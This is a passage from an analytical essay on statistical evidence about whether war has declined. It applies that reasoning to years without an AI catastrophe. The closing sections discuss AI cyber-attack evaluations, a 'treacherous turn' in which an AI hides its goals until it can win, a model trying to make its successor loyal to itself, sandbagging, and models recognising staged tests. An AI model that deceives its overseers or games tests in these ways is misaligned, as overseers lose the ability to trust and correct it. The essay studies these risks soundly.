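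Braumoeller then looked for dates at which the rate changed. He compared the rate before and after each possible date, then shuffled the data thousands of times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. The rate of clashes rose gradually over most of two centuries and fell by more than half at the end of the Cold War. He considered that fall real and very large, but the overall pattern contradicts the idea of a long, steady decline. A simple count of wars, including colonial wars and wars between groups that were not states, showed no change at any date. He could not convert that count into a rate, because nobody has a list of all the colonies and other groups that might have fought.

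Escalation is the chance that a war of one size grows to a larger one. In a power law, this chance depends only on the ratio between the sizes. With a tail index of 0.53, a war that has killed 10,000 people has a 30 per cent chance of killing 100,000, and one that has killed 100,000 has the same chance of killing a million. On logarithmic axes, the number of wars above each size falls along a straight line, and a shallower line means wars escalate more readily. Braumoeller compared the lines for different periods after 1815 and found no significant change in slope.

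He explained the pattern with a game in which two players start in the middle of a football field and toss a coin. Each toss moves them one yard towards one end or the other and costs each player a dollar. Most games end fairly soon, but a few go back and forth for a very long time and become ruinous, as the fighting in the First World War did. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) later supported the emphasis on escalation. It examined the yearly death tolls of wars since 1946 and found that the largest wars became so large because the fighting intensified over time. Models without escalation did not produce wars as large as the real ones.

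Braumoeller found no decline in the deadliness of individual wars, whether he measured it by battle deaths alone, as a share of the population of the countries at war, or as a share of world population. This is compatible with Pinker's observation that a smaller share of humanity now dies in war in a typical year. Braumoeller compared war to pandemics, which kill few people in most years and enormous numbers in a few. Better battlefield medicine makes the result more worrying, because wounded soldiers survive more often than they did in 1815, yet individual wars have not become less deadly.

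For the long peace, Braumoeller considered *systemic wars*, which involve most of the great powers. *An End to War?*, a project page from the Mershon Center, his university's institute for security studies, gives an average of two per century over the past five centuries, or a 2 per cent chance each year. At that rate, the chance of 70 years without one is 0.98^70, or 24 per cent. By the rule of three, ruling out an unchanged rate would take 3/0.02 = 150 years without a systemic war, the figure Braumoeller reported. Pinker counted wars between great powers, which were much more common, and put the chance of a similar period without one at about one in a thousand.

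The chance of a long quiet run therefore depends mostly on which events one counts. Clauset estimates that a war as deadly in battle as the Second World War happens about once in 161 years. Setting that beside the other two rates gives:

| Event | Average gap | Chance of 70 quiet years | Quiet years needed to rule out the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic war (Braumoeller) | 50 years | 24% | 150 |
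| More than 5 million deaths (Cirillo and Taleb) | 93 years | 47% | 280 |
| As many battle deaths as the Second World War (Clauset) | 161 years | 65% | 480 |

Braumoeller found it reassuring that he and Clauset reached similar results by different methods, but both relied on the Correlates of War data for the sizes of wars, so any flaw in those data would affect both results. The project lists only twenty-odd states for the early nineteenth century, almost all of them European. Braumoeller did not know whether adding the missing states would raise or lower the early rate of conflict, because it would add both wars and opportunities for war. Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, considers Braumoeller's book the definitive test of whether war declined up to the early 2000s. He also reports that he and his colleagues found several wars after 1945 that the project had missed,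 including one between France and Tunisia in 1961.

### How large a change could go unnoticed?

Researchers sometimes claim more than the tests support when they describe these results to the public. In Mershon Center's *What's preventing next world war*, Braumoeller says of the escalation process that led to the world wars that "Nothing has changed". In the university's account of his work, Clauset says that efforts to create peace "have not changed the frequency of war", at least statistically speaking. But failing to find a significant change does not show that there was none. The economist Spagat criticizes *Only the Dead* on this point, arguing that Braumoeller failed to find a difference between the slopes before and after the Second World War and then treated the two distributions as identical.

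The technical work is more careful. Cirillo and Taleb write that the data are "not in favor (nor against) a structural change in violence", although they claim in their introduction to refute the idea of a more peaceful world. Clauset writes in his chapter that the analysis can rule out only a dramatic change, and that any test is weak because there have been so few large wars.

If the rate of large wars had halved after 1939, a standard test at the 5 per cent level would have only about a 39 per cent chance of detecting the change (its *statistical power*), given 24 large wars in all. If the rate had fallen by three quarters, the power would be about 85 per cent. So the record is reasonable evidence against a fall of three quarters or more, but the rate could easily have halved without the test detecting it, and a halving would still save millions of lives.

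The same counts slightly favour a halving. Given 24 large wars, the split of 19 before 1940 and five after is about 3.3 times as likely if the rate halved as if it stayed the same. Someone who began with even odds on the two would now put the probability of a halving at 77 per cent. That figure is somewhat too high, because people chose a halving and a break around 1940 after seeing the data. Still, a result that is not statistically significant can be a good reason to change one's mind a little.

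The AI record cannot support even this kind of comparison, because it has no violent early period like the one before 1945.

A constant worldwide total can also hide real changes. Clauset calls it a profound mystery that the record of wars looks so stable when population, technology and the number of states changed so much. One possible explanation is that Europe became more peaceful as wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. If so, the stability is partly a coincidence, and there may be real causes of peace in Europe that the world total does not show.

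Clauset accepts that there is substantial evidence, independent of these counts, that democracy, alliances and trade make war less likely. But he warns that democracies can become autocracies, alliances can collapse, and closer economic ties may provoke the nationalism that leads to war. Someone who understands why the great powers have stayed at peace could therefore have good grounds for optimism long before the 100 to 140 years have passed, but would also need to know whether those causes will last.

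## What is the evidence that war did decline, and has it held up?

In an essay attacking Pinker's book, Nassim Taleb called the long peace a statistical illusion. Pinker replied in *Fooled by Belligerence* that he had described the past, not forecast the future. He said that wars between great powers and between rich countries had almost stopped, and that he had repeatedly said a violent shock was still possible. He also agreed that no single number can sum up the danger, because war could become less likely while the worst imaginable war became more destructive.

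Spagat describes Pinker's thesis in similar terms, as a jagged and reversible decline that came mostly after 1945. Braumoeller's finding that clashes between states did not decline steadily over two centuries therefore does little to refute it. But most readers want to know whether the peace will last, and they can't judge that from a description of the past without an explanation of why war declined.

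Pinker pointed out that if nothing had changed, France and Germany would be as likely to fight now as in earlier centuries, and their 67 years of peace would be luck. France fought Germany or Prussia three times between 1870 and 1945, or once every 25 years. At that rate, the chance of 67 years without a war was 7 per cent. Counting from 1815 instead gives one war every 43 years and a 21 per cent chance. But people trust this peace mostly because the two countries share a currency, a parliament and a military alliance, rather than because of such percentages.

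Pinker relied on evidence of that kind. States had almost stopped conquering territory, rich countries no longer planned wars against each other, and conscription had fallen sharply, as had military spending as a share of the economy. Scholars had noticed many of these changes more than three decades earlier, so nobody picked them afterwards to fit a lucky run.

Such signs are valuable because governments set budgets and recruit soldiers every year, while a test based on world wars takes centuries. But a sign is evidence of less danger only to the extent that it would be less likely if the danger were unchanged. Smaller armies are weak evidence because they could have another cause. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (van Weezel, 2020) cites research that links the shrinking of armies since 1970 to better guided missiles. The signs can also reverse. Russia set out to conquer territory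 in Ukraine in 2022, and several European countries have raised military spending or brought back conscription. These changes are evidence that the danger has grown, if the earlier trends were evidence that it had fallen.

Pinker also complained that people who warn of the worst case can answer every failed prediction with "Just you wait!", so that nothing could prove them wrong. He had in mind predictions that nuclear terrorism was highly probable by 1990, 2000, 2005 or 2010. He is right about forecasts with dates. Suppose someone thought two forecasters equally likely to be right, and one put the chance of nuclear terrorism by 2010 at 75 per cent while the other put it at 5 per cent. When 2010 ended without an attack, that person should have given the first forecaster only a 21 per cent chance of being right. The complaint does not apply to Braumoeller's estimate of two systemic wars per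 century, which evidence could refute, though only after about 150 years without such a war.

### Looking for a turning point

A change-point test looks for a date at which the pattern of wars changed. The analyst lists the wars in order, splits the list at every possible date, and fits a separate distribution to each side. Two distributions always fit at least as well as one, so the test subtracts a penalty for the extra complexity. It chooses the split that minimises

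misfit before the split + misfit after the split + penalty

and reports a change only if this total is lower than the misfit of a single distribution.

In a 2018 blog post for the University of Oslo, the statistician Nils Lid Hjort compared earlier and later wars among the 51 largest in Clauset's data. The difference was clearest when he split the list in February 1965, at the start of the main phase of the Vietnam War. If sizes follow a power law above a minimum, the logarithm of the ratio of a war's size to the minimum averages 1/a, where a is the tail index. That average was 2.22 for the 37 wars before the split and 1.08 for the 14 after it, so the tail index rose from 0.45 to 0.93. With the lower index, 11 per cent of wars above the minimum would kill more than a million soldiers, compared with 1 per cent for the higher index.

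A comparison of the two groups gives p = 0.007, but Hjort chose the date because it made the difference largest. Anyone who tries dozens of dates and reports the best one will often get a small p-value by luck. A broader test that did not single out a date failed to reject the hypothesis of no change, and a version designed to detect a single break gave p = 0.06. Hjort called it plausible that war had declined but warned that the date was very uncertain.

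*Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) models all 95 interstate wars instead of only the largest. It finds some evidence of a change, with 1950 as the most likely date. Slides from the University of Oslo apply a method by Cunen and Hjort to the same wars. The median size of wars did not change significantly, but the size that only a quarter of wars exceed did (p = 0.022). This supports a decline in the size of wars even without dividing deaths by population. But the most likely date of the change moved by 15 years when the researchers changed the model, so that date is uncertain.

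Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, allowed for any number of changes and did not assume a power law. They first tested the available methods on artificial series of 600 wars, in which the tail index changed from 1.05 to 1.55 halfway through. Most methods failed, and many reported changes that did not exist. Even with the best method, only about a third of the reported changes lay within eight wars of the real one. They therefore ran two versions with different penalties and had high confidence only in changes that both found.

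The journal version, by Fagan, Knight and colleagues, covers civil and colonial wars as well as wars between states. In the Correlates of War data, both versions of the test found changes in 1913 and 1946 in death tolls unadjusted for population. Wars between non-state groups showed no change, which is reassuring because it suggests the method doesn't find turning points everywhere. In a second list of wars, by the political scientist Kristian Gleditsch, the two versions did not agree on any date for the unadjusted death tolls.

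These dates point more to an exceptionally violent period from about 1910 to 1950 than to a long decline. That is evidence against an unchanging process, but it is less reassuring about the future, because a world that entered such a period once could do so again. Because the test uses dates only to order the wars, it can show that wars became smaller but not that they became rarer.

### Where the result depends on population

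World population grew from 2.5 billion in 1950 to 6.9 billion in 2010. Dividing war deaths by population therefore makes a war that killed 100,000 soldiers in 2010 count as little more than a third as large as one that killed 100,000 in 1950. Several of the findings that support a decline depend on this adjustment.

Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, recount that two of them, Spagat and van Weezel, had earlier compared wars before and after 1945 and 1950. They found a shift towards smaller wars after 1950, but only relative to world population. Their method took the share of early wars above some size and asked how surprising the later wars would be if that share had not changed. In Gleditsch's list, 362 wars began from 1816 to 1945 and 212 began later. The three largest relative to population were all in the earlier group. If 3 in 362 wars are that large, the chance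 of seeing none among the next 212 is

(359/362)^212 ≈ 0.17

The fourth largest war was the second phase of the Chinese Civil War, which began soon after 1945. Lowering the threshold to include it raises the probability to 0.47. But if the later period starts after 1950 instead of 1945, both the Chinese Civil War and the Korean War fall into the earlier period. The test then rejects the hypothesis of no change for a wide range of war sizes, so the evidence for a change goes from weak to strong.

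van Weezel also estimated the probability of a decline directly, using 570 wars. The calculation splits the list at each year from 1859 to 1970, compares the share of wars above various sizes on either side, and averages the results. With unadjusted death tolls, the probability of a decline never exceeds 37 per cent. With tolls divided by world population, it stays above 66 per cent for every split from 1940 on and is highest for 1947. Climate scientists conventionally call something "likely" at about 66 per cent. The unadjusted figure is slightly too low, because one of the sizes in the average is 1,000 deaths. Every war on the list is at least that large, so no decline at that size is possible.

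*Is War Less Deadly?*, a chapter of an online textbook, reaches a similar result with a newer list of wars. Deaths per war show no trend since 1816, but they fall when divided by the population of the world, the population of the countries at war or the size of their armies. Braumoeller found no decline even relative to the population of the countries at war, so whether deaths fell by that measure seems to depend on the choice of data or method.

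Fagan and colleagues caution that dividing battle deaths by population can create or hide a turning point. They found one in the 1950s in the adjusted data and attributed it mainly to a sharp change in population at the time. The adjustment is useful for measuring how likely a randomly chosen person was to die in battle. It is less useful for estimating the chance of another world war, because a war that kills 20 million soldiers does not become less likely just because more people are alive.

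### A different list of wars

Clauset's tests and much of Braumoeller's work used the Correlates of War list of wars between states, which Spagat and colleagues consider unfit for the purpose. For the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, it includes a war only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. It therefore lists no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and none in China until 1884, decades after the Opium Wars. It also leaves out the American, Russian, Spanish and Chinese civil wars. Its coverage nominally starts in 1816, just after the Napoleonic Wars, but the first war it lists began in 1823. Most of these gaps make the nineteenth century look too peaceful, which makes a later decline harder to see.

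They turned to Project Mars, a list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 compiled by the political scientist Jason Lyall. A conventional war is one in which organised armies, whether or not they belong to recognised states, fight each other in direct battle and at least 500 people die on the battlefield. In the Correlates of War data, wars began half as often in the nineteenth century as they did later. Project Mars instead shows a decline, from about 1.5 new wars a year in the nineteenth century to 1.04 a year from 1900 to 1950 and 0.8 a year after 1950.

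To test for a change, they calculated how many wars should have begun from 1951 to 2011 if the rate of the previous 151 years had continued. If N wars of a given size began in those 151 years, the expected number for the next 61 is N × 61/151. Their counts give these results:

| Soldiers killed | Wars begun 1800–1950 | Expected 1951–2011 | Actual 1951–2011 | Chance of so few if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
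| At least about 500 | 203 | 82 | 49 | below 0.01% |
| More than 4,178 (the median) | 98 | 40 | 28 | just over 3% |
| More than 100,000 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 62% |

Conventional wars as a whole became 40 per cent less frequent, and luck is a very poor explanation for that. The test somewhat overstates the evidence because it treats the early rate as known exactly. Allowing for uncertainty about both rates raises the first probability to about 0.05 per cent, which is still tiny, and the second to about 6 per cent.

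Wars that killed more than 100,000 soldiers did not become less frequent after 1950. One began about every 15 years both before and after the end of that year. Seven of the ten earlier wars began between 1900 and 1950, however, so such wars did become half as common as in that unusually violent period. The comparison also depends on the date of the split, because Spagat and colleagues date wars by their first year and so count the Korean War in the earlier period. If the later period began in 1950 instead of 1951, it would contain five wars of this size, compared with the 3.7 implied by the earlier rate.

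Adjusting for population again makes the evidence for a decline much stronger. It is then statistically significant at the usual level for all thresholds up to about 2.7 deaths per 100,000 people, or about 200,000 deaths at today's world population.

### How probable is a decline?

Spagat and colleagues also used Bayes' rule to estimate how likely it is that war declined, which a p-value does not measure. They started with a gamma distribution for the rate of new wars after 1950, centred on an earlier rate, and updated it with the 49 wars that followed. They then repeatedly drew one rate at random from each of the original and updated distributions and counted how often the updated rate was lower.

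The answer was 91 per cent when they centred the prior on the average rate from 1800 to 1950, and 79 per cent when they used the lower rate from 1900 to 1950. These figures are cautious because they include the spread of the prior as uncertainty about the past. Comparing the two observed rates directly, with no prior opinion about either, gives more than 99.9 per cent for the longer baseline and about 90 per cent for the shorter one. A substantial part of the fall had happened by 1900, before nuclear weapons or the United Nations existed, so they cannot explain all of it.

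For larger wars, the probabilities move closer to 50 per cent, and for the very largest some fall below it. This is partly because there are so few large wars. But the counts of wars with more than 100,000 deaths, ten before the split and four after it, are also about 1.8 times as likely if the rate stayed the same as if it halved. Clauset's counts, which used a lower threshold and an earlier break, were 3.3 times as likely if the rate halved as if it stayed the same. Neither ratio is large enough to settle the question.

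Better medicine may account for part of the decline in smaller wars. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal argues that modern armies save many soldiers who would once have died. According to *Is War Less Deadly?*, about three soldiers used to be wounded for each one killed, and in countries with modern militaries the ratio is now closer to ten to one. At the newer ratio, fighting that wounds or kills 2,000 soldiers would cause about 180 deaths instead of 500, and the war would drop off a list with a 500-death threshold.

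If war sizes between 500 deaths and the median follow a power law, such medicine would remove about 28 per cent of wars from the list. Many armies still lack good medical care, so medicine could explain at most that much of the 40 per cent fall. Spagat and colleagues accept the effect but see it as one cause of the decline, because the lives saved are real. That is reasonable for measuring harm, but a decline caused by better medicine doesn't show that governments have become less willing to fight.

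Other omissions make a decline harder to find. Battle deaths exclude civilians and soldiers who died of disease. In every US war before the Second World War, disease killed more American soldiers than combat did. The Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China probably killed tens of millions of people, but Project Mars records only about 100,000 of those deaths.

Spagat and colleagues also make a historical case for 1950. In the Korean War, North Korea tried to conquer the South, and then the United States and its allies tried to conquer the North. Both attempts ended in disaster. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that American leaders took the idea of limited war seriously only after this experience. The United States, the Soviet Union and China went on competing, but they became more careful about trying to change borders by force.

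This mechanism is plausible and doesn't depend on counting wars. But earlier studies had already identified 1950 as a turning point from the numbers, and historians can find important events near almost any date. Fagan and colleagues warn that looking for a cause to support each turning point risks bias. The case would be stronger if someone had predicted in 1953 that wars would become about 40 per cent less frequent.

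### How much could the tests have missed?

Studies that found no change usually had little chance of detecting one. Spagat and colleagues calculated the statistical power of their own test for wars above the median size. If such wars had become 30 per cent less frequent after 1950, the test would have detected the change less than half the time. It would probably have missed falls of 10 or 20 per cent even if wars had been as frequent as in the nineteenth century.

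The problem is worse for the largest wars. The earlier rate implied about four wars with more than 100,000 battle deaths from 1951 to 2011. At that rate, the chance of at most one is 9 per cent and the chance of none is 1.8 per cent, so a test at the 2.5 per cent level can report a decline only if there are none. If the true rate had halved, the chance of none would be about 13 per cent, so the test would miss the decline about 87 per cent of the time. It would miss a fall of three quarters 64 per cent of the time.

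The same weakness affects tests of whether the distribution of war sizes has changed. In 2024 Spagat, Fagan and van Weezel wrote a working paper on it with the title "Underpowered Power Law Research and the Decline of War Question". Suppose the tail index rose from 0.5 to 0.7 after the Second World War. Wars at least 1,000 times the minimum size would become four times as rare relative to other wars, because

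1,000^(−0.5) / 1,000^(−0.7) = 1,000^0.2 ≈ 4

That would be an enormous improvement, but an ordinary test at the 5 per cent level would detect it only about 20 per cent of the time, because Clauset's power law covers just 51 wars. About 34 of them began before the end of the Second World War and 17 afterwards. Even with 50 wars in each period, the chance of detecting the change would be only 39 per cent.

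Spagat and colleagues got a similar result by simulation. They repeatedly drew samples of 50 wars from a distribution with a tail index of 0.7. In 15 per cent of the samples, the estimated index was below 0.6. Most researchers would have treated those estimates as indistinguishable from Clauset's 0.53.

This is a strong objection to the claim that nothing has changed, but it is not evidence of a decline, because a weak test would also find no change if none had occurred. Clauset had already accepted much of this objection when he wrote that the data could rule out only a dramatic change.

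According to *Is War Less Deadly?*, the 2024 paper also argues that a lognormal distribution describes war sizes better than a power law. As with nuclear accidents, the two distributions differ little within the recorded range, but a lognormal makes events far larger than any on record much less likely.

### The record since 2011

Project Mars's data end in 2011, and armed conflict has become more common since then. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) reported in 2026 that there were 65 state-based conflicts in 2025, eight of them between states. Both numbers were the highest since 1946. A state-based conflict involves at least one government and causes at least 25 battle deaths in a year.

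These figures contradict the idea that armed conflict in general is becoming rarer, which had some support in the years after the Cold War. They are weaker evidence about the chance of a world war. The threshold of 25 deaths is about a thousandth of Clauset's threshold for a large war. The total also includes every conflict active during the year, so it can rise because old conflicts continue rather than because more begin. Most of the 65 conflicts were fought within states, and a local insurgency is unlikely to draw in several great powers.

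Still, more wars between states mean more chances for one to escalate. If Clauset's tail index of 0.53 is right and states have not become better at stopping escalation, a war between states that has killed 10,000 soldiers has about a 2.6 per cent chance of eventually killing 10 million. The 2025 figures should therefore raise estimates of the chance of a world war somewhat, even though the long peace between great powers has continued.

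Spagat and colleagues found no good evidence of a decline by 2011 in the largest quarter of conventional wars. They calculated that twenty quieter years could change this finding, but that four more wars of that size by 2031 would prevent the change. By March 2023, the war in Ukraine was almost certainly large enough to count as one. Spagat and colleagues cautiously predicted that the next few decades would look more like 1951–2011 than like 1800–1950, but noted that the war in Ukraine or climate change might already have reversed the trend.

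### What carries over to other quiet runs

A short record is often not enough to reject the starting hypothesis, whatever it is. Four years without an AI catastrophe are too few to reject either the hypothesis that AI is harmless or the hypothesis that it causes a catastrophe every two years on average. So someone who demands proof of danger and someone who demands proof of safety can each say that the other hasn't provided it. A likelihood ratio avoids this stalemate by comparing how probable the record is under each hypothesis.

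It also helps to calculate a test's power before interpreting its result, and to try several size thresholds, because small events may become rarer while large ones do not. Conventional wars became 40 per cent less frequent, but the largest wars did not become rarer. Minor AI incidents could likewise become rarer without any change in the risk of a catastrophe.

A rate can fall simply because its denominator grows. Mershon Center's *Is War Really Disappearing?* explains that conflicts per pair of countries fell partly because the world gained many small, weak countries that were too far apart to fight, so Braumoeller left such pairs out. Harm per use of AI could similarly fall if people began using it for billions more harmless tasks.

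Evidence about the causes of peace, such as the institutions that connect France and Germany, is often more informative than waiting for more years of data, but it needs the same scrutiny as the counts of wars.

Many large wars preceded the long peace, so researchers could estimate an earlier rate of war and ask whether it had fallen. They have no agreed AI catastrophe from which to estimate such a rate, so any claim that AI has become safer has to rest on other evidence.

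## What if the danger grows as AI becomes more capable?

Four years without a catastrophe put an upper limit of 0.75 a year on the rate of catastrophes only if AI was as dangerous in 2023 as it is now. But the AI of 2023 could do far less than today's. If it was also far less dangerous, the absence of catastrophes then is weak evidence about the risk now.

### When the hazard keeps doubling

Suppose the hazard rate is λ today and has doubled every D years until now. Each doubling period carried half as much hazard as the one after it, so the total for the whole past is finite, however far back it goes:

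total past hazard = λ × D/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × D × λ

If the hazard doubles every year, the coming year will carry as much hazard as all past years combined. Each total is 1.44λ, where λ is today's hazard per year. The coming year's total is more than λ because the hazard will climb from λ to 2λ during the year.

The effect on the four years since ChatGPT's release depends on how fast the hazard changes:

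| How the hazard changes | Years at today's rate with the same total hazard as the last four | 95% upper limit on today's rate | Hazard in the coming year compared with the last four together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 0.72 | 4.2 a year | 3 times as much |
| Doubles every year | 1.35 | 2.2 a year | about the same |
| Doubles every ten years | 3.5 | 0.86 a year | 30% |
| Stays constant | 4 | 0.75 a year | 25% |
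| Halves every year | 21.6 | 0.14 a year | 3% |

Slow growth in the danger hardly changes how reassuring a run of years without catastrophe is, but fast growth removes most of the reassurance. Someone who thinks today's rate of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.001 a year should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50 to 40 per cent after such a run if the danger has been constant, but only to 47 per cent if it has doubled every year.

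We can't tell from the quiet years which row of the table is right. If we assume that the hazard is now 0.2 a year, four quiet years had a 45 per cent chance if the hazard has been constant and a 76 per cent chance if it has doubled annually, so they are evidence for growth. If we assume instead that the hazard was 0.01 a year at the end of 2022, four quiet years had a 96 per cent chance if it stayed there and an 81 per cent chance if it doubled annually, so the same years are evidence for a constant hazard.

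Measurements of what AI can do give some idea of how fast the danger might grow. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute of the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete reliably, measured by the time human experts would need. In February 2026 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with every eight months in its November 2025 estimate. If the danger doubled as quickly, the entire past record would be equivalent to less than seven months of exposure at today's level of danger.

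But the hazard may not grow in proportion to the length of hacking tasks. If it grew only with the square root of task length, it would double every 9.4 months. If defenders gained as much from AI as attackers did, it might not grow at all.

### Dangers that begin at a threshold

Some dangers may increase suddenly as AI becomes more capable. An amateur who wants to make a pandemic virus might need help with every stage of the laboratory work, so an AI that could help with only nine stages out of ten would cause no pandemics. Perrier's threshold model is an extreme version of this. It assumes no losses below the threshold, so we can't use years spent below it to estimate the hazard above it.

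A quiet year still provides some information if we don't know whether AI has crossed the threshold. Suppose someone thinks three possibilities are equally likely: AI crossed a threshold a year ago and the hazard has been 0.3 a year since then, the threshold lies ahead, or there is no such threshold. After a quiet year, the first possibility falls from 33 to 27 per cent likely, and each of the others rises to about 36.5 per cent. The year makes it less likely that the danger is already here, but it doesn't help us tell whether a threshold lies ahead or there is none.

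### How quickly a record can go out of date

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts. The institute then built harder simulations, and the hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

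The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the institute's cyber simulation, while the model's two successors succeeded in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra 12. The institute had spent five months on the simulation, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he had expected it to remain unsolved for a lot longer.

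Anyone who had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol could have truthfully reported that it had never broken into such a network, but no one could have learned from that record what the models that replaced it within months could do. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before the institute published its results, so Astra has been publicly available for about 1 per cent of the time since ChatGPT's release.

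Smooth progress can produce a jump like this, because a modest gain in reliability at each step can turn almost certain failure at a long task into almost certain success. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the attack in 3 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent per step it completes 72 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it completes 97 per cent. This is only a rough picture, because real models can retry a failed step.

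Other tests found a smaller change. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks, compares the same two generations on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate on hard challenges rose from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, and neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult class.

The Zero Energy result also measures capability under favourable conditions. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start. A real catastrophe would also require someone to attempt such an attack (or an AI to begin one itself), the safeguards to fail, and the target to be something on which many lives depend. The result is strong evidence that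 limited capability has become a weaker barrier to catastrophe, but it doesn't measure these other barriers.

### State hazard and step hazard

Economists have begun to build growing danger into formal models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state hazard and step hazard. *State hazard* comes from operating an AI model at a given level of capability, and it accumulates for as long as the model is in use. *Step hazard* comes from moving to a more capable model, which might behave in unexpected ways, and it accumulates with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes.

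Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, not 1,000 deaths. If F is the level of capability, the hazard rate is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

where h(F) is the state hazard per month, k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of ln 2, or about 0.69, in S halves both kinds of hazard.

If most of the danger is state hazard, each month that we use today's models without a catastrophe is evidence about how dangerous those models are. If most of it is step hazard, the strength of the evidence depends on the number of advances rather than the number of months. A pause in development could then last for years without a catastrophe and provide no evidence about the next advance. Even ten advances without a catastrophe would be compatible with a risk of up to 26 per cent for each advance,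 assuming all ten were equally dangerous.

Slowing down leaves the total step hazard unchanged but adds months of state hazard, unless safety researchers use the extra time well. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites work by Trammell and Aschenbrenner finding that faster development can reduce total risk when staying at the current level of technology is dangerous.

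The numerical example spans an 18-month "takeoff period", which begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. Without any slowdown, the probability of catastrophe during the period is 75 per cent, which corresponds to a total hazard of ln 4, or 1.39. Three quarters of this hazard falls in the second half of the growth in capability. Because progress accelerates, that half covers only about the last three months.

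Imagine that the world gets through the first half. A quarter of the hazard is then in the past, and the probability of catastrophe in the rest of the period is

1 − e^(−0.75 × ln 4) ≈ 65 per cent

So 15 months without a catastrophe lower the estimate only from 75 to 65 per cent. If the same total hazard were spread evenly over the 18 months, the estimate would fall to 20 per cent.

That calculation assumes the model is right. Someone who thought this model and one with no risk were equally likely would start with a 37.5 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the dangerous model is right, there is a 71 per cent chance of getting through the first half safely, so surviving it would lower the probability of that model from 50 to 41 per cent. The chance of a later catastrophe would then be about 27 per cent. People who are unsure about the model can therefore learn more from survival than people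 who are sure of it.

The 75 per cent figure is an assumption from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 policy proposal by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group gives the number "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how fast such a takeoff would be and how hard it is to make AI share human goals. The concentration of danger near the end is also an assumption, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) identifies as such in a table of the model's inputs. AI Futures Project suggests that the early stages of takeoff might carry less risk, but nobody has data on how much less.

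Gan also considers a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe, which surviving the first half would lower to 19 per cent. If only half of the hazard came in the second half, the 75 per cent probability in the earlier case would fall to 50 per cent.

Gan's calculation excludes the years since ChatGPT's release because it counts hazard only from when AI fully automates software engineering. Members of the AI Futures Project gave median dates for that milestone between 2027 and 2030. If they are right, the absence of catastrophe since 2022 is not evidence for or against the 75 per cent figure.

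### An AI that behaves well until it can succeed

Some researchers worry about an AI that has goals of its own and understands that people would correct it if they discovered those goals. Such a system might cooperate as long as people could stop it, and act against them only when it expected to win. Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn".

Before that point, we would expect no catastrophe whether the AI is safe or is behaving well for strategic reasons, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Someone who thought in 2022 that strategic good behaviour was 5 per cent likely should not have changed that figure much because of the years without catastrophe.

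Strategic good behaviour can still make up a growing share of the remaining danger. Suppose that in 2022 this person also gave a 10 per cent probability to criminals using AI to cause a catastrophe every two years on average, and 85 per cent to AI being safe. After four quiet years, the 10 per cent falls to about 1.5, while the 5 per cent for strategic good behaviour rises to 5.5. The total probability of danger has fallen by more than half, from 15 to 7 per cent, but strategic good behaviour now accounts for nearly four fifths of it. This may be one reason why people who worry about AI seem to shift towards explanations that quiet years don't make less likely, though making excuses would produce the same shift.

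Critics object that no observation could count against the hypothesis if misbehaviour shows that AI is dangerous and good behaviour shows that it is hiding something. They are right about anyone who treats good behaviour as a sign of danger. A likelihood ratio of 1 means that quiet years are equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true. Quiet years therefore neither support nor refute it, and the case for taking it seriously has to rest on something else.

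Other predictions do follow from the hypothesis. A system that waits for the right time to act has to judge that time correctly, and companies run enormous numbers of copies of their AI systems. If each of a million copies had a one-in-a-million chance of acting too early, the chance that none did would be only 37 per cent. The absence of premature attempts is therefore evidence against waiting systems with imperfect judgement, provided that someone would have noticed the attempts. The AI Futures Project describes a possible attempt in which a company catches a model trying to make the next model loyal to it instead of to people.

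Testers can also stage opportunities for a model to misbehave. Suppose they put a model in 100 situations where it could apparently gain some advantage unseen, and a scheming model would try to do so 5 per cent of the time. A scheming model would have a 0.6 per cent chance of passing all 100 tests, so a perfect score would be strong evidence that the model was not scheming. But if the model could recognise every test, a perfect score would be worthless as evidence. The value of these tests therefore depends largely on whether testers can build situations that a capable model can't tell from real ones.

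Another possible sign is hidden ability. The AI Futures Project considers the risk that companies will deliberately make their models underperform in official tests, and thinks further training on the tested tasks would probably expose this. The same method might expose a model that hid its abilities without the company's involvement.

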